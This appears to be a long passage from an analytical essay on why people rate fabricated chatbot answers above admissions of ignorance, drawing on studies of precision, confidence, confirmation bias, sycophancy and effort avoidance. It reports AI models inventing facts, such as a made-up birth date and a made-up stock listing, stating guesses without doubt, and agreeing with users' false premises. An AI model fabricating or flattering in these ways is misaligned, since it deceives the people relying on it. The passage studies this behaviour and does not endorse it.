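This example is weaker evidence of a preference for precision than it looks, because the narrow range's midpoint was also slightly closer to the true value of 159 (145 is 14 away, while the wide range's midpoint of 175 is 16 away). Two further examples in *Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (Yaniv and Foster, 1990) have the same feature. In one, the person is 39, which is 2 years from the midpoint of 40–42 but 6.5 years from the midpoint of 25–40. People who treat the midpoint as the speaker's best guess could choose the narrow range in all three cases without caring about precision.

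Fabricated answers are often much further from the truth. An estimate of 140–150 countries still gives someone a rough idea of the size of the United Nations, but an answer about an investment fund doesn't help someone looking for an association of people who work in film.

To test the trade-off between accuracy and precision, Isengildina and Mattos asked 39 students how much they would hypothetically pay for forecasts of a share price, each given as a range. In the model that best fitted the answers, students offered about $4.10 more for a range that contained the final price and $2.46 less for every extra dollar of width. Isengildina and Mattos conclude that containing the truth matters most. But at those rates, a range that contains the price loses its premium if it is about $1.70 wider than one that misses, ignoring how far the narrower range misses by.

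### "I don't know" as the widest estimate

The same formula can score an admission of ignorance. Among other questions, Yaniv and Foster asked students when the University of Chicago was founded (the right answer is 1892). Students who knew nothing were supposed to mark the whole period from 1700 to 1989, which makes "I don't know" the widest possible estimate.

| Reply | Error relative to width | Penalty for vagueness | Score (lower is better) |
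|---|---|---|---|
| "1885" | 7.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| "In the 1880s" | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| "I don't know" (1700–1989) | 0.2 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

Once people know the right answer, they prefer "I don't know" to an exact year that is seven years off. But someone who asks a chatbot doesn't know the right answer, so they have only the reply's precision to help them guess how wrong it is.

This works quite well with human speakers. Yaniv and Foster had 44 students answer 42 general questions and choose how precise to be. The students' errors grew with the width of their ranges, and the typical error was about 0.7 times the width. A listener who expects the same ratio from every speaker will expect "1885" to be less than a year off and "in the 1880s" to be about seven years off. The first term of the formula is 0.7 for both replies, so the penalty for vagueness decides the ranking, with the false exact year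 best and "I don't know" worst.

The students' precise answers deserved some trust because the students gave them selectively. When they chose the most precise scale, they were right 56% of the time. If they had used it for every question, they would have been right only 5% of the time. A model that gives an exact answer to every question isn't selective in this way, but readers who judge it as they would a person will expect it to be.

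DeepSeek-V3's guess that Adam Kalai was born on 3 July shows how badly the rule can fail. The guess was precise to the day but wrong by at least about two months, roughly 60 times its width. Only 1.8% of the students' answers were wrong by more than ten times their width.

Timing also gives informative answers an advantage over honest, vague ones. Yaniv and Foster point out that listeners reward a speaker for being informative as soon as they hear the answer, but can reward accuracy only when they learn the truth. A user who never learns the truth therefore rewards only informativeness.

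People feel this pressure when they answer questions themselves. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people often gave answers more precise than their own confidence justified, particularly when they knew little, even though they could be as vague as they liked. A "don't know" option let them avoid the conflict between being informative and being right. So people's precision is an imperfect sign of knowledge too. When Yaniv and Foster asked people for ranges they were 95% sure contained the right answer, only 43% of the ranges did.

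Preferring a more specific answer may sometimes be sensible. The philosopher Mandelkern and a co-author argue that good guesses balance accuracy against informativeness. Someone asked who will win the Republican nomination may say "Trump", although "Trump or DeSantis" is more likely to be right. The listener knows this is a guess, because nobody can look up the result of a future election. But birthdays can be looked up, so a person who asks a chatbot for one has no such reason to suspect a guess.

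Zhang and Schwarz (2012) found that a number's precision stopped affecting consumers' judgments when the speaker seemed to lack relevant knowledge or to be untrustworthy. This supports the idea that people use precision to infer what a speaker knows. But that inference can't fully explain a preference for false answers, because participants in the experiments by Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues preferred false replies even though they knew that ChatGPT lacked the information.

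### How confident a plain statement sounds

Confidence affects readers in much the same way as precision. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people rely on a speaker's confidence because, without other information, they assume a confident speaker is more likely to be right. Psychologists call this shortcut the confidence heuristic.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used a game about obscure capital cities to test whether an AI's wording affects people's reliance on it. An imaginary AI called Marvin answered each question, and 25 participants decided whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later. They saw only the opening words of the reply, such as "I think it's...", without the name of the city, so their choices could depend only on how Marvin introduced the answer.

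| Opening of the reply | Share of participants who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm 100% certain it's" | 96% |
| Plain statement, such as "The answer is" | 86% |
| "I'm fairly certain it's" | 64% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "I don't know, maybe it's" | 4% |

Participants relied on Marvin 89% of the time across all the openings that expressed certainty, barely more than for plain statements. They relied on openings that expressed doubt 9.5% of the time. An answer can therefore sound confident just by leaving out any sign of doubt, as most fabricated answers do.

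Looking up an answer that Marvin is unsure of is the right thing to do, especially when it has no downside, so the low figure for doubtful openings does not mean that people disliked them. The figure for plain statements is more worrying, because people treated the absence of a warning as a reason to believe.

For the models of the time, this was a mistake. When Zhou and colleagues tested nine models in 2023, the models almost always gave plain statements unless a prompt asked how sure they were. When prompts did ask, answers that expressed certainty were right only 53% of the time and doubtful answers 32%, on questions where random guessing would score 25%. The models' stated confidence therefore carried some information, but even a "certain" answer was barely worth relying on if a right answer gained one point and a wrong one lost one. If a wrong answer lost three points instead, relying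 on the "certain" answers would lose an average of 0.88 points per question.

### Catching a confident source in error

Confidence can backfire when people discover that the speaker was wrong. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that an error damaged witnesses more if they had been confident about it. In one comparison, described in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, people at first found a confident witness to a car accident more credible than an unconfident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, people found the unconfident witness more credible.

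MacCoun and colleagues conclude that people care about calibration when they can see it. When someone was unsure about a claim that turned out to be false, their doubt was justified, which makes their confident statements more believable. Recognising this seems to be harder than noticing errors. In the four experiments reported in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredited badly calibrated speakers but children aged five and six did not, although the children considered confidence and accuracy separately.

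Zhou and colleagues studied what happens when people get feedback after every answer. New groups of 25 people played 50 rounds with Marvin, this time seeing complete answers. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for looking up the answer themselves. When Marvin expressed certainty only about right answers and doubt only about wrong ones, players made the right decision 97% of the time. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers removed the worst-performing fifth of participants to exclude people who were not trying.

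Another group played with an overconfident Marvin, which gave five wrong answers confidently in the first 20 rounds. Players relied on those wrong answers 73% of the time. The paper treats this as relying too much, but it is hard to fault under the game's scoring. About 10 of Marvin's roughly 15 confident answers in those rounds were right, which is above the 50% needed to break even. Relying on all of them would have earned 10 − 5 = 5 points, and the reported rates imply that players earned about 4.9. If each error had taken away 3 points, relying on every confident answer would have lost 5 points.

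Five early errors apparently made these players distrust Marvin even after it became reliable. In the remaining 30 rounds, Marvin was perfectly calibrated, but they made the right decision only 86% of the time. They relied on doubtful answers 9% of the time overall. If that rate held in the later rounds, it would explain only about a third of their mistakes, and the rest would have come from looking up confident answers that were right. A group that had seen five right answers marked as doubtful recovered much better, making the right decision 98% of the time.

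In the witness experiment, discovering errors reversed people's preference, while in the game people kept trusting confident answers more than doubtful ones. This makes sense because both witnesses had made a mistake, so confidence no longer identified the more accurate one. The overconfident Marvin's doubtful answers were always wrong, so its confident answers were still more likely to be right.

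People get much less feedback in ordinary chatbot use than in either experiment. They usually ask because they don't know the answer, and nobody tells them right away whether the reply was correct. They may discover an error weeks later, when they have forgotten how sure the model sounded, or never. So a confident made-up answer keeps its advantage, and a model gets no credit for admitting ignorance at the right time.

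### Uncertain advice that people accept

People accept some expressions of uncertainty, even without feedback. In Gaertig and Simmons' *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), 4,806 people across 11 studies received advice about an uncertain event and then made a forecast. As in earlier research, they judged confident advisers more favourably than advisers who said they were "not sure". But they did not dislike advisers who gave a range of outcomes, a numerical probability, or a statement that one outcome was more likely than another.

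When participants chose directly between two advisers, most preferred the one who expressed uncertainty, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. The one exception was that people disliked hearing "probably" from an otherwise confident adviser. In later experiments, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) gave an adviser's forecast a confidence interval, a range that shows how far off an estimate might be. In all but one of those experiments, participants were more likely to choose the adviser's forecast over their own when it came with an interval, although the difference was not always significant.

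Much of the apparent conflict with the confidence heuristic comes from how advisers express uncertainty. A listener who hears "I'm not sure" learns something about the adviser but nothing about the event, while "There is a 60% chance of rain" describes the event and can help the listener decide whether to take an umbrella. Giving a percentage may even make the adviser look more expert, since estimating a probability seems to require knowledge.

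The researchers also measured different things. Gaertig and Simmons mostly measured how people rated advice, while Zhou and colleagues, in their first game, measured whether people relied on a reply. A person can value a warning that a reply is uncertain and still sensibly look up the answer rather than rely on the reply.

How people judge an adviser's doubt may also depend on the kind of question. *Evaluating Point and Range Predictions Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty* (Rude, Fox and Hershfield, 2023) distinguishes between uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge and uncertainty due to chance. Nobody knows the score of a football match beforehand, so an adviser who gives a range is being realistic and one who is certain is claiming too much. But many people know a country's capital, so doubt suggests that the adviser doesn't. This distinction may help explain why Papenmeier and colleagues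 found no clear penalty for a program that abstained on ambiguous phrases.

Most questions that lead to fabricated answers ask for an established fact, such as the name of a capital city, so the favourable results for uncertain forecasts may not apply to them. A bare "I don't know" also gives the listener no range or probability, whereas "Sometime in autumn" at least rules out three quarters of the year.

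## Confirmation bias in judging a model's answer

Detail, precision and confidence matter most to readers who have nothing to compare an answer with. But people often suspect the answer before they ask. For example, someone who has slept better since giving up coffee and asks a chatbot whether caffeine is unhealthy will compare the reply with that experience.

Confirmation bias can affect how a user words a question, reads the reply, weighs it against existing beliefs, and decides whether to look further. Unlike "I don't know", a fabricated answer can seem to support the user's beliefs at each stage.

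### Wording the question

In psychologist Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task (1960), participants try to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. They know that 2-4-6 follows the rule, and they can propose other sets to find out whether those do too. Batista and Griffiths (2026) write in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that participants typically propose, overwhelmingly, sets that fit the rule they already have in mind.

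Suppose a participant guesses "increasing even numbers" and proposes 8-10-12. The experimenter says yes, and the participant becomes more confident. But the real rule is just "increasing numbers", so the answer would have been yes under either rule. If the participant had proposed 3-5-7, the experimenter would also have said yes, which would have shown that the guess was wrong.

Proposing examples that fit one's guess is called positive testing. The psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that positive testing is often sensible, especially when what one is looking for is rare. Suppose someone suspects that strawberries always give them a rash and that nothing else does. If they are wrong, and the rash appears at random on 1% of days, eating strawberries will reveal the mistake 99% of the time, because no rash will follow. Avoiding strawberries for a day will reveal it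 only 1% of the time. Positive testing fails in Wason's task because every set that fits the participant's guess also fits the real rule, so the test can never come out negative.

Asking "Which investment fund is PGGB?" is a positive test of the guess that PGGB is a fund. The test works well if the source names a fund only when PGGB is one. If a model makes up a fund whenever the question assumes one, the user will get the same kind of answer whether the guess is right or wrong, as with 8-10-12. "I don't know" would at least not support the guess.

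Models often accept what a question assumes. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked five AI assistants to analyse famous poems but named the wrong poet. The assistants could identify the real poets when asked directly, yet they frequently repeated the user's mistake. Researchers call this excessive agreement sycophancy. Even a wrong answer suggested with the words "I'm really not sure" reduced one model's accuracy by as much as 27%.

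Newer models still have this problem. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on messages that invited them to agree with doubtful claims. Adding a profile of the user directly before the message increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

### How often people ask one-sided questions

Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, asked 768 people what they believed about topics such as caffeine and future gas prices, and what they would type into Google to learn more. Between 9% and 34% of the search terms were one-sided, depending on the topic. People's beliefs predicted the direction of their search terms only weakly, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24. In another study, where people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were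 unsure about, the correlation was 0.34. Only 8% said they had worded their search to confirm what they believed, so most of the bias was probably unintentional.

One-sided wording in a query can considerably change what people believe afterwards. Leung and Urminsky showed 774 people ChatGPT's reply to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". On nuclear energy, gas prices and crime, the two groups' beliefs then differed by about half a standard deviation, so the average person in one group had a more positive belief than about 69% of the other group. This happened even though the replies also mentioned the opposing view.

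However, the wording of a search explains only a small part of why beliefs survive it. In a study of 751 people, Leung and Urminsky measured beliefs about caffeine before and after a Google search. Among people who used their own search terms, those who started one point higher on the scale ended 0.64 points higher on average. When everyone used the same balanced term, the figure fell only to 0.55. It may be partly reasonable that beliefs still persisted, since a page of search results shouldn't outweigh everything a person already knows about caffeine.

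People may ask more one-sided questions of a chatbot than of a search engine. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, had 115 people research a controversial subject, such as student debt, before writing a short essay. Some used a conventional search engine and others a chatbot, both drawing on the same balanced collection of 47 documents. The researchers counted how many of each person's queries favoured their existing view and how many opposed it. The difference was 1.5% of all queries with the search engine, 15.0% with the chatbot, and 16.2% with a chatbot that also gave references.

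People made about 3.5 queries each with the chatbots, so a difference of 15% amounts to one extra favourable query for every two people. The queries did not noticeably change people's opinions or the arguments in their essays, perhaps because the chatbots gave balanced answers. A model that fabricates support for whatever the question assumes would not protect people in this way.

### Reading the reply

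A reply usually contains several points, and readers may pay more attention to those they agree with. Someone who suspects that PGGB is a fund might read Claude's invented stock exchange listing as further evidence. "I don't know" offers no such support, but a hedged answer could, because the reader may remember "it might be a fund" and forget "but I'm not sure".

The evidence that people read chatbot answers selectively is weak. In Sharma, Liao and Xiao's experiment, chatbot users spent an average of 117 seconds on answers that favoured their view and 79 seconds on answers that opposed it. They also gave favourable answers more thumbs-up, 0.29 per person compared with 0.21. But they gave them more thumbs-down too, 0.08 compared with 0.04, the opposite of what we would expect if they simply liked agreement. A simpler explanation is that they asked more questions that favoured their view,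 and so had more favourable answers to read and rate.

### Weighing the reply

Even people who read both sides may not treat them equally. In a 1979 study, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave people mixed evidence about capital punishment. According to Leung and Urminsky, participants mostly accepted the evidence that supported their view and ignored or dismissed the rest.

Leung and Urminsky found that balanced answers can still change people's minds on less divisive topics. They had 793 people ask a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. One version gave the most relevant answer, while the other covered several perspectives. People who used the broader version ended up with beliefs about ageing that were 0.58 points more positive, and they found its answers just as useful and relevant. People may therefore like answers that confirm their beliefs but still be satisfied with answers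 that don't.

A reader can also use a belief to judge the source. After their searches, the participants in Sharma, Liao and Xiao's first experiment rated their trust in two new articles on a five-point scale. The article that agreed with them averaged 3.83, and the one that didn't averaged 3.15. Some of this difference may be justified, because agreement with a well-founded belief is some evidence that a source is accurate. This reasoning can lead a reader to trust a fabricated answer that happens to match their beliefs, but it can't support "I don't know", because the reader's beliefs about the subject don't show whether the model knows the answer.

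People also seem worse at noticing bias when it favours them. In a second experiment, Sharma, Liao and Xiao set up some chatbots to support the user's opinion, others to oppose it, and others to stay neutral. Participants recognised that the opposing chatbots were biased against them, but those who used the supportive chatbots did not rate them as significantly more biased than the neutral ones.

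*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when people asked for personal advice. In the study, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, people rated the quality of the endorsing model's replies 0.46 points higher and their willingness to return to it 0.61 points higher. They were also more convinced that they had been right, by about one point. Participants often called a model "objective" or "fair" when it merely repeated their views.

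These ratings may reflect more than confirmation bias, because telling people they behaved well compliments them as well as supporting a belief. Without a neutral model for comparison, we also can't tell how much of the difference came from liking approval and how much from disliking criticism.

### Deciding to stop

An answer that seems to confirm a belief gives people a reason to stop looking. Batista and Griffiths tested how such answers affect confidence in a version of Wason's task with 557 participants. The hidden rule was "three even numbers", in any order. Participants first saw the set 2-4-6. Instead of proposing their own sets, they told an AI assistant (GPT-5.1) what they thought the rule was, and it showed them another set that followed the real rule. They saw three sets in all and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 each time.

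| How the assistant chose the numbers | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

A fifth group, whose assistant was instructed to praise the participant's thinking, found the rule 11.8% of the time. Much like the deliberately confirming assistant, the ordinary one made people more confident even though very few had found the rule. Random numbers helped five times as many people find it. Most of that group still failed, but they became less sure of their wrong answers.

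Of the people who saw random numbers, 16% left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose assistant confirmed their guesses. This makes the comparison less reliable, though it probably can't explain the difference in success. If we counted everyone who left the random group as failing to find the rule, the group's success rate would still be about 25%.

Batista and Griffiths argue that an agreeable assistant can mislead even a perfectly rational person with no confirmation bias. Suppose, for example, that all the numbers are between 2 and 20, and that a participant thinks the rule is equally likely to be "even numbers that increase by two" or "any three even numbers". Eight sets fit the narrow rule, from 2-4-6 to 16-18-20, while 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 fit the broad one. The assistant shows 8-10-12. If it had picked at random from the sets that fit the real rule,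 the chance of this set would be 1/8 under the narrow rule and 1/1,000 under the broad one. The set would be 125 times as likely under the narrow rule, so the participant should become over 99% sure (125/126) that the narrow rule is right.

But if the assistant chose 8-10-12 because it fitted the participant's guess, the participant would have seen it whichever rule was true, and should still think the two rules equally likely. The mistake is to assume that the assistant picked its examples independently of the guess. Someone who asks a leading question and receives a fabricated answer may make the same mistake. So a user who becomes more confident because of an agreeable answer isn't necessarily biased.

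More confidence should make people stop sooner, but the evidence for this is limited. Batista and Griffiths fixed the number of rounds, so their participants couldn't choose when to stop. Participants in the second experiment by Sharma, Liao and Xiao could stop after three queries. They averaged 3.65 queries with a chatbot that supported their opinion and 3.88 with one that opposed it. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance. With about 75 people in each group, the data are compatible with anything from 0.15 fewer to 0.6 more queries when the chatbot disagreed.

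The supportive chatbots had a much clearer effect on what people asked. With these chatbots, the share of queries that favoured the user's view was 43 percentage points higher than the share that opposed it, compared with 16 points for neutral chatbots and 12 for opposing ones. Agreement may therefore have more effect on keeping a search one-sided than on ending it.

If so, persuading people to search for longer may not help much. Leung and Urminsky asked half of a group of 130 people to do a second search about caffeine. The final beliefs of people who searched twice were at least as closely tied to their initial beliefs as in the group that searched only once. In another study, it worked better to ask people, before they searched, to consider how the opposite search term might have changed their beliefs. This roughly halved the difference in beliefs between people who searched for caffeine's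 benefits and those who searched for its risks, from 1.67 points to 0.87.

"I don't know" might interrupt this cycle, because it gives the user neither an answer to accept nor a claim to build the next question on. But the user may still reword the question until the model gives an answer.

### How strongly raters favour agreement

Preference data show whether people also favour agreement when they choose between two replies. Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed 15,000 such choices from a collection published by Anthropic. They used GPT-4 to compare the replies on 23 features, such as how truthful, friendly or concise they were. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the chance that people would prefer a reply, all else being equal.

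Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of which reply people preferred, though an authoritative tone mattered more in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%.

Agreeing with a user who is right is usually good, so people who prefer agreement don't necessarily prefer falsehood. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore used a language model to judge how much each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They analysed three collections of human choices: Anthropic's, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which has choices from people in five countries.

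| Collection | More agreeable reply won | Replies agreed equally | Less agreeable reply won | Wins for the more agreeable reply, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had made a valid factual claim. The results conflicted when the user was wrong. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, people preferred the more agreeable reply by 23.4 percentage points on Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in Anthropic's data, but preferred the less agreeable one by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. People's preference for unjustified agreement therefore seems to depend heavily on who is choosing and what the researchers ask them to do. A reward model could still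 learn a general preference for agreement from data in which most of the agreement is justified.

The people who make these choices may not hold the beliefs in question. Anthropic's raters had to choose as if they had written the requests themselves. In another experiment by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, raters compared replies that corrected a misconception someone else had expressed with persuasive replies that endorsed it. They usually preferred the correction, though less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. This shows that a persuasive argument can fool people who have no stake in the belief, which is a different problem from confirmation bias. Chatbot Arena's users are a better test of confirmation bias because they ask their own questions.

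### How much of the preference this explains

Confirmation bias can't easily explain the choices in the experiments by Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues. The researchers did not report measuring what participants already believed about the events in the questions. Participants with no opinion had nothing to confirm, and any who may have had one were told that the answer was false. If someone believes that a certain film won an award, a reply that names the film doesn't support the belief when the instructions label that reply false. If anything, the label is evidence against the belief. Confirmation bias would matter here only if people ignored the label, and most participants seem to have understood it.

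Confirmation bias could have played a larger part in the study by Nahar and colleagues, where many of the questions were about popular misconceptions. For example, a participant who had always heard that swallowed gum stays in the stomach for years might have believed a fabricated answer that repeated this, and rated it as more accurate.

Even so, the effect of agreement looks too small to explain why people dislike refusals. Nahar and colleagues' participants rated their satisfaction with fabricated answers at least one point higher, and usually more, than with refusals on a five-point scale. In the conversations about personal conflicts, participants rated quality less than half a point higher on a seven-point scale when the model endorsed them than when it disapproved. The comparison is rough because the experiments are so different, but it suggests that people care more about getting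 an answer than about whether it agrees with them.

### Reactions that depend on what the user expects

If confirmation bias affects how people react to "I don't know", their reaction should depend on what they expected to hear. A tenant who is convinced that the landlord has broken the law and asks a chatbot to confirm it should resent "I don't know" more than a tenant with no opinion. Someone who takes an expensive supplement and fears that it doesn't work might welcome "I don't know", because it is less upsetting than "no".

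The supplement example involves both belief and hope, which can conflict. A person may expect bad news from a medical test while hoping for good news. This person should prefer an answer that confirms the bad news to "I don't know" if people mainly want support for their beliefs, but should prefer "I don't know" if people mainly want support for their hopes.

The experiments on agreement were not designed to test these predictions. Sharma, Liao and Xiao measured people's opinions in advance but compared supportive, neutral and opposing chatbots, none of which was meant to admit ignorance. Cheng and colleagues compared only approval with disapproval, but they observed that people often interpreted neutral replies as implicit approval, so it is plausible that some users would treat "I don't know" as permission to keep believing what they like.

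Researchers could test for confirmation bias directly by first asking people what they believe, how sure they are, and which answer they hope for. They would then randomly give each person a fabricated answer that supports their belief, a fabricated answer that contradicts it, or an admission of ignorance. If confirmation bias matters, people with stronger beliefs should rate the supportive answer further above "I don't know" than people with weaker beliefs do. Ratings from people with no prior belief would show how much of the preference for fabricated answers remains without confirmation bias.

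## Avoiding the effort of thinking and checking

When people have no opinion on a question, an answer can't confirm what they already believe. They still have to decide whether to think about the answer, check it or simply accept it, and accepting it takes the least effort.

People can accept a false answer because cognitive load makes them less able to check it or because effort aversion makes them less willing to. Someone who misses a contradiction because they are reading the reply during a meeting needs fewer distractions, while someone who has a free afternoon and still doesn't check needs a reason to, such as money at stake.

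### Choosing the easier deck

*Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (Kool, McGuire and colleagues, 2010) directly tested psychologists' long-held assumption that people avoid mental effort. In the first experiment, 43 people chose 500 times between two on-screen decks of cards. Each card showed a coloured number. If it was blue, participants had to say whether it was less than five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. Both tasks are easy, but switching between them takes effort. In one deck, the colour matched the previous card 90% of the time, and in the other only 10%. Nobody told participants about this difference, yet they chose the deck with less switching 68% of the time.

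Participants believed that the session would last an hour however fast they worked, so they probably didn't choose the easier deck to finish sooner. Fourteen of them made more mistakes with the easier deck and still chose it 80% of the time, which suggests they weren't trying to avoid mistakes. Twelve said they had never noticed a difference between the decks, even after the researchers described it. They still chose the easier deck 71% of the time on average, so they were probably not trying to please the researchers.

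Easy tasks are also quicker, so a later experiment separated effort from speed. Participants won a game by either filling or clearing a board, a few squares at a time, and each goal needed a different rule for which key to press. In most games the board changed partway through. For example, someone filling the board might find it almost empty, so clearing it would now be faster but would mean switching rules. After such a change, participants pursued the slower goal 43% of the time, compared with 34% at the start of a game, when they had no rule to give up. In a group that earned 1 or 10 cents per game, the figures were 32% after a change and 30% at the start, too close to tell apart. People therefore accepted a delay to avoid effort, but not when they were paid even a very small amount.

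Other researchers have repeated the basic result. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, 811 people chose the easier option 65% of the time. In *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice*, which used a different pair of tasks, the figure was 87%.

The evidence on who avoids effort most is mixed. Kool and colleagues found that people who slowed down more when switching tasks avoided switching more, but that experiment had only 19 participants. In the study of 811 people, those with higher IQs avoided effort slightly more (a correlation of 0.21), so effort aversion is not limited to people who find thinking difficult.

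### Whether thinking is unpleasant

These experiments measured what people chose, but not how effort felt to them. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) combined 170 studies in which 4,670 people did 358 tasks, from simulated flying missions to sorting sounds. Afterwards, participants rated their mental effort and frustration on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. Each extra point of effort was associated with 0.85 extra points of frustration on average. This link appeared in every kind of task and group that the researchers examined, though it was weaker in studies from Asia.

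Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, argue that this doesn't show that thinking is inherently unpleasant. They say the questionnaire's effort item measures how difficult a task is rather than how intensely people think. If so, some of the frustration may come from struggling or failing. They add that the studies may not have included thinking that people chose to do for its own sake, which theories of motivation predict will feel good.

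David and colleagues note that the studies measured effort without manipulating it, so frustration could have made tasks feel more effortful, rather than effort causing frustration. Most participants also received the same pay no matter how demanding their task was, so they may have resented being underpaid for hard work.

People seek out some effort, since millions play chess and solve crosswords. Need for cognition is psychologists' term for a person's tendency to engage in and enjoy effortful thinking. Rewards can also make people and animals more willing to work. In one experiment, some rats had to run back and forth five times to earn food, while others had to run only once. The first group later worked harder at pressing a lever.

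Kool and colleagues compare a crossword solver to a weightlifter, who puts up with the effort because something else makes up for it. David and colleagues go further and predict that even keen chess players, who enjoy winning and feeling competent, find the effort itself unpleasant. This prediction is hard to test because players experience the effort and the satisfaction together. The dispute probably matters less for chatbots, because someone who asks a chatbot for a fact has usually decided not to work out the answer, whereas a crossword solver wants to work it out.

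### Who has to finish the job

Suppose a cat owner asks a chatbot whether a houseplant is safe for cats. If the chatbot says "I don't know", the owner still has to look the plant up in a reliable source. If it makes up a "yes", there seems to be nothing left to do. The owner has learned nothing about the plant in either case, but this is obvious only when the chatbot admits it doesn't know.

"I don't know" also leaves the user with work to do immediately, while any harm from a false answer comes later or never. If the cat falls ill a month later, the owner may blame its food and so have no reason to trust the chatbot less or check its next answer.

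People quickly learn to avoid effort because they feel it immediately. In one experiment by Kool and colleagues, participants showed no preference in the first five minutes but strongly favoured the easier option by the third five-minute round. People could hardly learn as quickly from a rare error whose cause they never discovered.

Schoolwork has a similar delay. *Faster Completion, Less Learning (2026)* found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and how much they learned. A student notices the saved time the same evening but might not discover the gap in their knowledge until an exam.

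Someone who wants a definite answer may also settle on the first one they get and hold on to it, because reopening the question would bring back the uncertainty and the work. This would fit the finding by Nahar and colleagues that people with a high need for closure gave better ratings to a system that never refused. It would also fit a study by Spatharioti and colleagues, cited in *The Decision to Verify*, in which people who researched products with an AI search tool tended to accept its first answer, even on difficult tasks where they were often wrong. Neither study shows that people held on to an answer after they had reason to doubt it.

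### When users stop saying "I don't know"

People can become much less willing to admit ignorance when an AI model's answer is available. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants all got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always reply "I don't know" or leave the answer blank.

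The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would probably make up an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. If it had been reliable, copying its answers would have been sensible, and a fall in "I don't know" replies would have been hard to criticise.

In Study 1a, 314 people either answered alone or could ask the model about each question. Those who answered alone said "I don't know" 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could ask the model. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so Study 1b, with 310 people, used answers saved from Study 1a. The shares were then 44% without the model and 3% with it.

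The other three studies tested whether money would make people more careful. Half the participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know". In Study 2 (812 people), participants also said how confident they were in each answer. Study 3 (843 people) left out the confidence question, in case it had encouraged guessing, and included a reminder of the payment every time. In Study 4 (853 people), the model's answer appeared automatically.

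| Study | Payment for accuracy | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The model's answers raised the share of wrong answers among unpaid participants in Study 2 from 55% to 89%. About half of the increase came from people who would otherwise have said "I don't know", and the rest from people who would otherwise have been right.

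Unpaid participants in Study 4 seem to have copied almost every suggestion. They got 7% right, and someone who copied every suggestion would have got about 6%, because only one of the 18 saved answers, a green turtle, was on the researchers' list of acceptable answers.

Unpaid participants in Study 2 were more confident but less accurate with the model. Without it, they got 28% of the questions right and rated their confidence at 29.6 on a scale from 0 to 100. With it, they got 10% right and rated their confidence at 75.9. If we read these ratings as percentages, participants were well calibrated on average without the model and overconfident with it.

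Payment made people ask the model less often. Requests fell from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six in Study 2, and from 5.3 to 4.5 in Study 3. Payment improved accuracy in Studies 2, 3 and 4 when the model was available, but it helped people who answered alone only in Study 2.

Even so, paid participants would have earned more by always saying "I don't know", which cost nothing. A right answer gained as much as a wrong one lost, so they needed to be more than 50% confident for answering to be worthwhile. At the rates in Study 3, a person answering six questions would have lost about 3 cents without the model and 36 cents with it.

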